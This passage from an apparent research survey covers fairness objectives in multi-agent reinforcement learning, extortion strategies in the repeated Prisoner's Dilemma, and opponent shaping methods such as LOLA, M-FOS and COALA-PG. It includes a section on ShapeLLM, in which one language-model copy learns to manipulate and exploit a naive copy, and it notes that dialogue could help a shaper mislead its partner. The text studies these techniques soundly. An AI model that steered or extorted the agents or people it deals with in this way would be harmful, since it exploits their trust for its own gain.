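A different approach gives all agents a shared goal that takes distribution into account. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, use proportional fairness, which maximises

Σⱼ log Vⱼ,

where Vⱼ is agent j's expected return. This is equivalent to maximising the product of the returns, much as the Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of gains. Tripling one agent's rewards adds the constant log 3 to the sum and does not change which outcome is best. An increase from 10 to 11 counts about as much as one from 30 to 33, so the objective handles payoffs of 0.5 and 1.5 without any scaling.

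It also gives the excluded agent in the territory example a large weight, because that agent's return is low. Fixed differences are harder to handle, because all returns must be positive and adding five years to every outcome would change the result.

In Cleanup with seven agents, groups trained on this objective collected about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 for groups that maximised total reward, where only two agents learned to harvest. All seven agents had the same payoffs and actions, so the experiment does not test how the objective works among unequal agents. Every agent must also adopt the shared goal, and a selfish agent could still take advantage of the rest.

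### Differences in skill and learning

Demir and colleagues' scaling would probably handle differences in learning ability badly. A slow learner's best result so far reflects its own poor play, so it may seem to be doing nearly as well as it can. Using the best result of a competent agent in the same position would show how far behind the slow learner is. But partners penalized for being ahead might then leave apples for an agent that has not learned to collect them.

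*Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare* (Ekpo, La and colleagues, 2025) includes skill in the definition of fairness. Its agents are simulated hospital workers who resuscitate a patient. The team's reward falls as a weighted average of two quantities rises: the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each agent does, and the skill lost by not giving each task to the most skilled agent.

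For example, suppose two workers share ten tasks, one with a skill of 1 on every task and the other with 0.5. An equal split has a Gini coefficient of 0 but loses 25 percent of the available skill. Giving every task to the better worker loses no skill but has a Gini coefficient of 0.5. The equal split scores better if workload has more than a third of the weight. As with Demir and colleagues' multipliers, the developer decides what counts as fair by choosing the weight.

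Ekpo and colleagues conclude that balancing workload alone may assign tasks to the wrong agents. Their method keeps skilled agents from being overworked and less skilled agents from getting tasks beyond their ability. It does not address exploitation, because the agents share one team reward and cannot gain at each other's expense.

Unequal learning is a more direct problem in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026). The paper generalises proportional fairness by weighting changes in each agent's return by roughly 1/V^α, where V is that agent's expected return. At α = 0 only the total return matters, α = 1 gives proportional fairness, and larger values favour the worst-off agent more strongly. If two agents have expected returns of 10 and 1, the agent with the lower return gets 10 times the other's weight at α = 1 and about 32 times at α = 1.5.

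Xu and colleagues prove that, in the idealised form of their method, each update leaves the shared objective at least as high as before. The proof requires positive rewards and a full view of the state. They contrast the method with inequity aversion and with Demir and colleagues' repaired version, where the reward for an action depends on past rewards as well as on the current state.

Training became unstable when α exceeded 1. The worst learner then dominated the objective, and if it failed to explore or got stuck, the whole group's updates became erratic. One version had sharp drops in apples collected in Cleanup at α = 1.5. Smaller policy updates partly solved this, and Xu and colleagues suggest freezing the best learners while the worst improve.

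## Extortion of agents that learn naively

When agents learn at different speeds, the faster one may be able to profit from the slower one's mistakes. A naive learner treats the other agents as fixed, so an agent that can predict the learner's updates can steer them. The theory began with a 2012 proof about fixed strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Researchers have since trained agents, including small language models, that find similar tactics by trial and error.

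### A fixed strategy that sets the terms

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) considers two players, X and Y, who play the game indefinitely with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. X remembers only the last round, so its strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each way that round could have ended.

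Press and Dyson proved that X can choose these probabilities so that the long-run average payoffs s_X and s_Y satisfy

s_X − P = k(s_Y − P)

whatever Y does. The number k is the extortion factor. At k = 3, X always gains three times as much over mutual defection as Y does. One strategy that enforces this is:

| Last round | Chance that X cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | 1/2 |
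| Only Y cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Suppose Y always cooperates, and let c be the share of rounds in which X cooperates too. In the long run this share stays constant, so

c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c),

which gives c = 7/11. Y earns 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91 per round. X earns the same amount from mutual cooperation plus 5 × 4/11 from its defections, about 3.73 in all. The gains over mutual defection are 0.91 and 2.73.

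If Y always defects, X soon stops cooperating too, and both earn 1. Y can raise its payoff above that only by raising X's three times as much, and both payoffs are highest when Y always cooperates. Y then earns 1.91, so X exploits it relative to mutual cooperation, which would give each of them 3. Y still earns more than it would from mutual defection.

Extortion is close to ordinary reciprocity, since the same family of strategies includes tit for tat at k = 1. Raising k makes X return slightly less cooperation than it receives. As k grows without limit, X's best payoff approaches 4.33, Y's approaches 1, and Y's gain from cooperating approaches zero.

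A longer memory would not help Y. Press and Dyson prove that for any longer-memory strategy Y uses, some strategy with a memory as short as X's would give X the same payoff. Y's weakness is that it does not consider that X might change its strategy in response to Y's behaviour. Press and Dyson simulated a player of this kind, which took small steps that raised its own payoff, against an extorter with k = 5. In every run, the player ended up at the extorter's preferred outcome, where the player received 1.59 and the extorter 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens.

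A player that expects X to respond faces an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with less. Refusing makes sense only if X might then lower k. If X has fixed its strategy and no longer responds to Y, refusing lowers Y's payoff without changing k.

### Looking one update ahead

Press and Dyson derived their strategies algebraically. In opponent shaping, an agent instead learns how to steer another agent's learning. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early method of this kind, called LOLA.

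Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. A naive agent 1 changes θ₁ in the direction that increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂), with θ₂ held fixed. A LOLA agent tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where

Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

is the next step it expects agent 2 to take, and η is the size of that step. To a first approximation, the LOLA agent moves θ₁ in the direction

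∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term is the naive update. The second combines how much a change in agent 2's policy would benefit agent 1 with how much agent 1 can alter the direction in which agent 2 learns.

A small example, which is illustrative and does not describe an experiment, shows what the second term does. It uses the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Agent 2 cooperates with probability y. Agent 1 cooperates with probability x if agent 2 cooperated in the last round, and otherwise defects. Their average payoffs are

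V₁ = 1 + 3y − xy and V₂ = 1 + 3xy − y.

Agent 1's payoff changes with x at a rate of −y, so a naive agent 1 learns to return less cooperation. Agent 2's payoff changes with y at a rate of 3x − 1, so agent 2 learns to cooperate while x is above 1/3 but eventually stops cooperating if x falls below that. LOLA adds the term η × (3 − x) × 3 to agent 1's update. With x = y = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the naive term is −0.5 and the extra term is 0.75, so a LOLA agent learns to return more cooperation.

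An agent that planned further ahead could earn even more by keeping x just above 1/3. Agent 2 would slowly learn to cooperate in every round and would earn barely more than 1 on average, while agent 1 would earn about 3.67. Looking ahead can therefore lead to either reciprocity or extortion.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection −2. A defector facing a cooperator gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3.

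| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and a naive learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit for tat and earned −1.04 each. A LOLA agent paired with a naive learner earned more than its partner, but both kinds of agent did better with a LOLA partner than with a less capable naive one.

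In its basic form, LOLA uses the other agent's exact parameters and assumes a particular learning rule and step size. Foerster and colleagues also had agents estimate each other's policies from behaviour in Coins, the game in which taking a coin of the other agent's colour reduces that agent's reward by 2. About 60 percent of the coins these agents took were their own colour, compared with about 80 percent when agents could see each other's parameters. Later methods such as Advantage Alignment avoid LOLA's second derivatives, which take a lot of computation and are noisy to estimate.

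### Planning over the whole course of learning

LOLA anticipates one small update. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, extended the horizon to a hundred. Their method, M-FOS, treats the opponent's entire course of learning as an environment to act in. Each step of this larger game has three parts:

1. The two agents play a full episode with their current policies.
2. The opponent updates its policy with its own learning rule.
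3. M-FOS chooses the policy it will use in the next episode.

After 100 steps, the opponent starts again from a random policy. M-FOS learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over all 100 episodes, so it can take a loss early on if this lets it earn more reward from the opponent later. It does not need access to the opponent's learning rule. In the matrix games it observes both agents' current policies, and in Coins it observes only how they have played.

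The table gives average scores in the same Prisoner's Dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used.

| Opponent | M-FOS | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against the naive learner, M-FOS played tit for tat until its opponent had become cooperative enough, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and outright defection. The opponent's policy swung back and forth in response, but it never caught up with the latest switch because a naive learner takes only a small step after each episode.

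This is worse for the opponent than Press and Dyson's extortion. An agent that always defects can never average less than −2, so the naive learner would have done better by always defecting instead of learning. M-FOS extorted its opponent and also profited from the time the opponent needed to find its best response.

To separate the two effects, Lu and colleagues gave M-FOS an opponent that could see its next policy and prepare for it with 1,000 learning steps. M-FOS then averaged −0.71 and played close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategy. The opponent's faster learning therefore reduced M-FOS's gains but did not stop the extortion, because the opponent still adapted to each new policy as if it were fixed.

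#### Exploiting an agent that looks ahead

Foerster and colleagues had tested whether a more sophisticated agent could exploit LOLA. Their agent, which anticipated a LOLA update instead of a naive one, earned −1.17 against LOLA's −1.14. They took this as a sign that there would be no arms race of ever deeper anticipation. M-FOS overturns that conclusion by earning −0.73 against LOLA's −2.09, but this result depended on the training method. Lu and colleagues used two methods and reported the better result for each opponent. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best policies, produced the agent that exploited LOLA. Training with PPO produced a draw, with −1.03 for M-FOS and −1.02 for LOLA.

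LOLA also has trouble with agents like itself. Each LOLA agent assumes that the other is naive and will adapt to it, which *COLA* (2022) calls "arrogant" behaviour. Lu and colleagues found the effects of this in Chicken, where two agents that both go straight lose 100 each. LOLA soon committed to going straight. A naive learner gave way, scoring −0.97 to LOLA's 0.94, but two LOLA agents averaged −85.96.

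In this game, committing first mattered more than planning further ahead. M-FOS normally started from a random policy, and LOLA was already going straight after one update, so M-FOS had to give way and scored −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its starting policy as well, it scored 0.5 and LOLA −1.5.

M-FOS also exploited a neural network in Coins. It scored 44.26 against a naive agent trained with PPO, which scored −24.62. Two such agents scored 4.25 each when they played each other.

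### Two copies of one language model

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this idea to language models. Its method, ShapeLLM, uses two copies of the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Both start with the same abilities. Each reads a description of the game and the result of the last round, then answers with a single token that stands for a move.

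The naive copy updates after every episode of 20 rounds. The other copy, the shaper, updates only after five episodes and is trained to maximise its total reward over all five. Its prompt also includes a running count of how often each outcome has occurred. The count continues across the naive copy's updates, so it gives the shaper some information about how its opponent is learning.

After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average payoffs per round over five training runs, or ten for the Chicken baseline. The last column, which follows from each game's payoffs, gives the highest average payoff the opponent could have guaranteed itself whatever the shaper did.

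| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Opponent | Opponent's guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 | 1 |

In Matching Pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Choosing at random guarantees an average of 0, so the opponent must have become almost completely predictable to lose nearly every round.

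The Prisoner's Dilemma has its usual payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, so a score of 3.96 against 0.10 means that the opponent cooperated in nearly every round, while the shaper cooperated in only about 3 percent. The shaper's score exceeds the limit of 3.67 that an extorter can earn from an opponent that insists on at least 1. During training, the shaper's cooperation dropped sharply, levelled off for a while, and then declined slowly as the opponent went on cooperating. The opponent may have failed to recover because an agent that almost never defects has few chances to learn that defecting scores higher.

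In Chicken, by contrast, the opponent's best response to a shaper that goes straight is to swerve, and the opponent earned the payoff that swerving guarantees. Two naive learners also always ended up with one going straight and the other swerving, but chance decided which. The shaper's advantage was that it always got the better role, going straight.

Opponents that started out more cooperative fared worse in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Those that initially cooperated about 75 percent of the time ended up with a payoff of 0.01 per round, compared with 0.07 for those that began at 25 percent. The shaper also had to cooperate for longer with the less cooperative opponents before it could exploit them.

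The two copies differed in what they learned from and when they learned. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the extra information was enough by giving one naive learner a count of outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both learners still earned 1.00. But the count restarted after each episode, so the test doesn't show which of the longer record, the slower updates or the longer planning horizon made the difference. They also trained a new shaper for each type of opponent, so their results don't show how well a shaper would do against a type it had not trained with.

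### When shaping helps both agents

The same method raised both agents' payoffs in two other games.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this Stag Hunt, agents that hunt stag together get 4 each, but an agent that hunts stag alone gets nothing. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hunting hare, which gave them 1 each. The shaper led its opponent to hunt stag in every run. In the altered Prisoner's Dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left all other payoffs unchanged. The opponent could still get 4 by defecting while the shaper cooperated, yet the pair cooperated almost all the time.

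The shaper's payoffs account for much of the difference between these results and the exploitative ones. In every game, the shaper steered its opponent towards the outcome with the highest payoff for the shaper. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is defecting against a cooperator, which has a payoff of 4. With the bonus, mutual cooperation has a higher payoff. A better model of how a partner learns therefore helps an agent reach its own goal, and the partner benefits only if that goal requires the partner to do well.

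An experiment with people had similar results. According to the essay *opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained agents against a neural network that imitated how people learn, then had the agents play against real people. An agent rewarded for its own earnings built trust and then betrayed it, while one rewarded for fairness led people to more equal outcomes.

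Making the shaper's objective more altruistic can also backfire. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered rewarding it with the sum of both agents' payoffs. Cooperating then raises the shaper's reward from 4 to 6 if the opponent cooperates and from 2 to 4 if it defects, so in equilibrium the shaper cooperates even though the opponent defects. The bonus for mutual cooperation avoids this because the shaper still does better by defecting against a defector.

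The outcome also depends on the other agent's abilities. Two M-FOS agents learned to cooperate even though each was selfish, but this result depends on which co-players they meet in training.

### Refusing an unfair share

A player can sometimes make extortion unprofitable by refusing to yield. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, identify fixed strategies that they call unbending. Against these, an extorter earns less the more it demands. One kind enforces a relation of its own. Suppose Y plays so that

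s_Y − R = 2(s_X − R),

which means that Y always falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff by twice as much as X does. X continues to enforce its own relation with a factor of k. Only one pair of payoffs satisfies both equations, and with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 it is:

| Extortion factor k | X's payoff | Y's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
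| 5 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

An extorter that adjusts k to maximise its own payoff will therefore lower k towards 1. Until it does, both players earn less if Y refuses to yield. At k = 3, Y earns 1.40 instead of 1.91, a loss of 0.51, while X loses 1.53.

A naive learner cannot hold out like this. Cooperating more raises its payoff, so it would drift towards full cooperation. A developer could give it a fixed, unyielding strategy, but it would then have to stop learning, at least until the extorter adapts.

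The side that changes more slowly has an advantage, whether it is the extorter or its partner. Press and Dyson assume a fixed extorter and an adapting partner, and Chen and Fu reverse these roles. ShapeLLM's shaper updated once for every five updates by its opponent, and in the main Prisoner's Dilemma experiment its learning rate was also a tenth of the opponent's. Some of the shaper's advantage may therefore have come from changing more slowly.

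#### How people respond

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing what kind of opponent they faced. Some programs were extortionate and others generous, and against all of them a student would have earned the most by always cooperating. Students cooperated in 34.2 percent of rounds with extorters and in 67.7 percent with generous programs. The extorters beat their opponents, but the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extorters.

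Against the stronger extorter, a student who resisted by cooperating 10 percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents per round, while the program lost 2.9 cents. A naive learner has no reason to accept a loss in order to make its opponent lose more.

Whether people resist extortion also seems to depend on whether resistance could work. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), participants knew they were playing against a computer, and the games were long. They eventually cooperated about as much with extorters as with generous programs, and extortion earned more. This fits Press and Dyson's account, since there is little point in teaching a program that will not change. Resistance can fail against people as well. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), extorters who received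 a bonus for beating their partners did not give in when those partners defected.

Unequal power makes people even less likely to refuse extortion. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, had one person play separate Prisoner's Dilemmas with two others. In one version, every ten rounds this person could replace either partner with someone waiting outside the game. Thirteen of the 29 people with this power became extorters, compared with one of 17 without it. The extorters cooperated less than their partners but still made cooperation worthwhile for them.

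Extorters earned 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners 16.1. In groups where the powerful player was not an extorter, both sides earned 22.1. The few partners who resisted an extorter typically soon lost their places. Refusal normally hurts both sides, but here the powerful player could find a new partner, while a partner who refused earned nothing for at least ten rounds. Even so, 16 of the 29 powerful players did not become extorters.

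### Known schedules and small games

The trained shapers faced opponents that learned on a regular schedule. M-FOS assumed that its opponent would update after every episode, and ShapeLLM's opponents updated after every 20 rounds. LOLA also assumes the size of each update. A partner that updated at irregular times, or only after comparing several episodes, would be harder to steer. It could also limit its losses by returning to defection whenever its average payoff fell below what defection guarantees. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this would limit a shaper to something like ordinary extortion, but it would not produce a fair split.

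The games are also very small. In the matrix games, each agent has two moves, and a policy that remembers one round needs only five numbers. The Coins grid in the M-FOS experiments is three squares by three. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2024), Khan, Willi and colleagues noted that researchers had evaluated opponent shaping only in simple environments, because higher-order derivatives are hard to estimate and methods like M-FOS are hard to scale.

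ShapeLLM uses a much larger network, but its agents still choose between two moves in games whose payoffs they know. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model and did not let the agents talk. They leave open whether larger models would shape others better or smaller ones would be easier to shape. Talking could help a shaper mislead its partner, but it could let the partner say in advance which offers it will refuse.

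## Training populations that mix different kinds of agent

An agent trained with M-FOS learned to extort naive learners, but two M-FOS agents learned to cooperate with each other. What a selfish agent learns therefore depends on its training population, the co-players it meets during training. Researchers have chosen these co-players either to make selfish agents cooperate or to prepare them for new partners.

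### How the choice of co-players affects learning

Instead of using self-play, the training system can keep many agents and draw a new group for each episode. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, kept 50 agents and ran 500 copies of a five-player game in parallel. They used population-based training, which adds slower evolution to ordinary reinforcement learning. While each agent updates its own policy, the system tracks average returns and replaces the networks and settings of unsuccessful agents with copies from successful ones. It also makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate.

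Training improves an agent's play only against the partners it meets. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses three games that show how much this matters. The last column, derived from the payoffs, gives the best choice for an agent that treats all partners alike when a share p of them cooperates.

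| Game | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, partner defects | Agent defects, partner cooperates | Both defect | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Cooperate if p > 1/2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | Defect if p > 1/2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Defect |

Adding cooperators to the population makes a selfish agent more cooperative in Stag Hunt and less cooperative in Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it makes no difference, unless the partners' later moves depend on how the agent treats them.

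### Naive learners as training partners

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, studied populations where some partners do respond in this way. They mixed naive learners with learning-aware agents, which take into account how their partners learn over many episodes. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

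They began with policies that remember one round, for which they could calculate the effect of every update exactly. The results depended on who trained with whom:

| Training partners of a learning-aware agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Naive learners only | It extorts them, even if it starts out always defecting |
| Another learning-aware agent, after both have learned to extort | The two cooperate |
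| Naive learners and learning-aware agents | The learning-aware agents cooperate with each other |
| Learning-aware agents only | Mutual defection |

The extortion policies closely resembled those of Press and Dyson. An extortion policy makes cooperation profitable for the other player, so when two extorters meet, each gains by cooperating more.

Agents that always defect give each other no reason to change. Adding naive learners changes this. If a learning-aware agent sometimes cooperates after a naive learner has cooperated, the naive learner is rewarded for cooperating and does so more often. Always defecting is then no longer a best response for the learning-aware agent. Tit for tat isn't stable in the mixed population either, because slightly different policies steer naive learners faster, but the policies that replaced it still cooperated fully with each other.

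The more capable agents therefore learned to cooperate with their equals by first learning to extort naive learners, which lacked a model of how others learn. They kept extorting naive learners afterwards. In a second set of experiments with larger networks, the learning-aware agents again cooperated with each other and extorted naive learners. They had to work out from a partner's play which kind it was.

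The learning-aware agents used a new learning rule called COALA-PG. Each naive learner played 16 games at once and averaged its experience over all of them before updating. A single move in one game had only a small effect on the update, but the update changed the learner's play in all 16. COALA-PG weights this delayed effect correctly, whereas M-FOS's rule gives too much weight to reward in the current episode. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same networks with M-FOS's rule, the learning-aware agents in the mixed population learned to defect. However, an M-FOS agent learned to cooperate when its learning-aware partner used COALA-PG, and both averaged a reward of about 0.85 per round.

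#### Unequal work in a small Cleanup game

Meulemans and colleagues also built a two-player version of Cleanup on a 5-by-4 grid, where either player can freeze the other for five steps by zapping it. Learning-aware agents that trained only with naive learners got those learners to zap less and do significantly more of the cleaning. With less waste in the river, more apples grew, and the naive learners earned more than they did alongside agents trained with other methods.

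Whether this is exploitation depends on the baseline, as it did with the beam holder in the apple commons. The naive learners did more than an equal share of the work, but they were better off than they would have been with a partner less able to steer them. When learning-aware agents trained in a mixed population and then played each other, they divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped less than agents trained with the other methods. The naive learners in that population started each run as copies of learning-aware agents, lacking only the memory of earlier episodes, so they were already competent at the game.

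#### Looking further ahead

The same account explains a result with LOLA, the method that anticipates a partner's next update. LOLA models its partner as a naive learner that starts from the partner's current policy. When it looks only a few updates ahead, the simulated learner still resembles the real partner, which may itself be an extorter, and pairs of LOLA agents learn to cooperate. When it looks 20 updates ahead, the simulated learner has drifted far from the real partner, so each agent tries to extort the other and both earn little. Meulemans and colleagues froze one of these far-sighted policies and trained a new naive learner against it, and the policy extorted that learner.

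### Random fixed policies as training partners

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) replaced the naive learners with partners that never learn. Their agents played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas with the same payoffs. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy with five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each way the previous round could have ended. The agents again had to infer what kind of partner they faced.

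Each learning agent used a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier rounds. The network's weights stay fixed during an episode, but its behaviour can change as it sees more of its partner's play, which is called in-context learning. Weis and colleagues trained the networks with either A2C, a standard actor-critic method, or predictive policy improvement (PPI). In PPI, the network learns to predict the whole course of a game, including its own moves, and simulates 15 rounds ahead before choosing a move. Across ten random seeds, both kinds of agent learned to cooperate with other learners.

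Weis and colleagues explain this in four steps, and they tested the first three separately:

1. An agent that trains only against random fixed policies learns to identify each partner's strategy during the episode and to switch to the best response.
2. This makes it vulnerable. Weis and colleagues froze such an agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it by exploiting its tendency to adapt.
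3. Two extorters then trained against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within episodes and then through lasting changes to their networks.
4. In the mixed population, all of this happens together. The fixed policies keep the agents adaptive, and adaptive agents can be steered by other learners, which leads to mutual extortion and then to cooperation.

In the second step, the new agent earned about 1.25 per round with A2C and about 0.9 with PPI. It can only earn 1.25 if the frozen agent averages 0.5 or less, which is half the reward for mutual cooperation. A score of 0.9 could come from an equal split, but the PPI agent also took the larger share of the reward. The third step was less reliable with A2C, where some pairs of extorters began to cooperate but later returned to mutual defection.

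Two changes to the mixed population also led to mutual defection. In one, Weis and colleagues removed the fixed policies, so agents met only other learners and had little reason to become adaptive. For PPI, they also changed the games used to pretrain the network, but A2C, which had no pretraining, ended in defection too.

In the other, they told each agent at the start whether its partner was a learner and, if not, which fixed policy it used. The agent no longer had to infer this from its partner's play, so its partner had less opportunity to steer it. Cooperation in this experiment therefore depended on agents not knowing what kind of partner they had. It might not emerge in a system that labels its weaker agents, or where an agent can recognise them immediately.

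### A partner that always cooperates

A weaker partner may be unable to retaliate or adapt, for example because it cannot observe what the other agent does. The payoffs show how a selfish agent would best respond to it. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent pays 1 whenever it cooperates and receives 2 whenever its partner does. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability a after the agent cooperates and with probability b after it defects. Always cooperating earns the agent 2a − 1 per round in the long run, and always defecting earns 2b. Cooperation therefore pays only if

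a − b > 1/2.

The table applies this condition to five fixed partners. These are calculated payoffs and do not come from an experiment.

| Fixed partner | Agent's best response | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | 2 | −1 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | Defect | 1 | −0.5 |
| Plays tit for tat but misses three-quarters of defections | Defect | 1.5 | −0.75 |
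| Plays tit for tat | Cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| Always defects | Defect | 0 | 0 |

A partner is exposed to exploitation when its moves depend too little on how the other agent treats it. A partner that cannot learn is not necessarily exposed, since tit for tat never changes and still gets full cooperation. But a tit-for-tat player has to notice more than half of all defections, while a partner that stops cooperating for good after the first defection it notices can miss far more of them.

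If a and b are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, only one random policy in eight passes this test and makes cooperation worthwhile. The fixed policies in the experiment also responded to their own last move, so this figure is approximate, but it suggests that half of the training population mostly rewarded defection.

The agents' behaviour is consistent with this. Partway through training in the mixed population, both kinds of agent defected at a high rate once they had identified a partner as a fixed policy unlike tit for tat. Weis and colleagues plot payoffs against particular fixed strategies but give no figures for an unconditional cooperator, and Meulemans and colleagues report no test against one. If these agents do find the best response to an unconditional cooperator, the cooperator will earn −1 per round, less than if it always defected.

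#### A direct test with unfamiliar cooperators

Madhushani and colleagues tested selfish agents against cooperators that they had not trained with. They first created a varied population using social value orientation, here with the reward

r cos θ + r̄ sin θ,

where r is the agent's own reward and r̄ the average reward of the others. At θ = 0° the agent is selfish. At 75° it values the others' reward nearly four times as much as its own, and at −15° it will give up a little reward to reduce theirs. For each two-player game, they trained four agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° and froze them. They then trained a selfish agent against these four.

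The games take place on a map where players collect green tokens for cooperation and red ones for defection. When one player hits the other with a beam, the mix of tokens each carries determines the payoffs. The unfamiliar partners came from *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of games and ready-made co-players for testing trained agents. They included unconditional cooperators and defectors, and several that retaliate.

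| Game | What the selfish agent did after training with varied partners |
|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors |
| Chicken | Tended to defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defected against everyone |

In Stag Hunt and Chicken, the agent learned to tell partners apart, whereas agents trained only with selfish partners did not adjust to whom they played with. It helped cooperators in Stag Hunt and exploited them in Chicken, because doing so earned it a higher reward. Under the games' payoffs, a fully exploited cooperator gets 2 instead of 3 in Chicken and 0 instead of 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Madhushani and colleagues report scores only for the agents under test, so the cooperators' actual losses are unknown.

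In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent defected even against partners that would have rewarded cooperation. Its four training partners had learned either to cooperate or to defect regardless of what it did, so it never learned that defecting could lower its reward. Varying how generous the training partners are is therefore not enough to prevent exploitation. Some also have to retaliate, as a minority of the random policies did in the experiment by Weis and colleagues.

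Madhushani and colleagues also varied the skill of the training partners by including copies saved at the start of training and partway through. In a five-player game where agents eat mushrooms that reward the eater, the other players or everyone, this raised the selfish agent's test score from 0.62 to 0.76, on a scale where the best agent in each test gets 1 and the worst gets 0. With selfish training partners, the score rose from 0.61 to 0.85. Training with less skilled partners clearly helped the agent itself, but the gain may have come either from cooperating better with its co-players or from taking more from them.

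### Populations with varied social preferences

The agents above were selfish, so they spared cooperators only when doing so increased their own reward. McKee and colleagues gave every agent in a population a social value orientation, using the version that penalises an agent for missing a target angle. They trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest where apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies once agents eat its last apple. Five agents from the population played in each episode. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around a mean. The table shows average collective return and equality for four of these settings.

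| Targets | Return, HarvestPatch | Equality, HarvestPatch | Return, Cleanup | Equality, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Varied, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

When every agent aimed to give all the reward to others (a target of 90°), most worked for the group and a few specialised in collecting the reward. The benevolent group divided the work similarly, with two of its five agents doing nearly all the cleaning. Populations with varied targets averaging 75° shared rewards much more evenly than the 90° populations in both games, and collected over three times as much reward in Cleanup.

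McKee and colleagues attribute the improvement to variety in the agents' targets, and across all their populations the median agent did earn more when targets varied. But they trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so the improvement may come from agents whose targets favored others' reward but still included some of their own. The two types of population share only one mean target, 45°, and variety made little difference at that mean.

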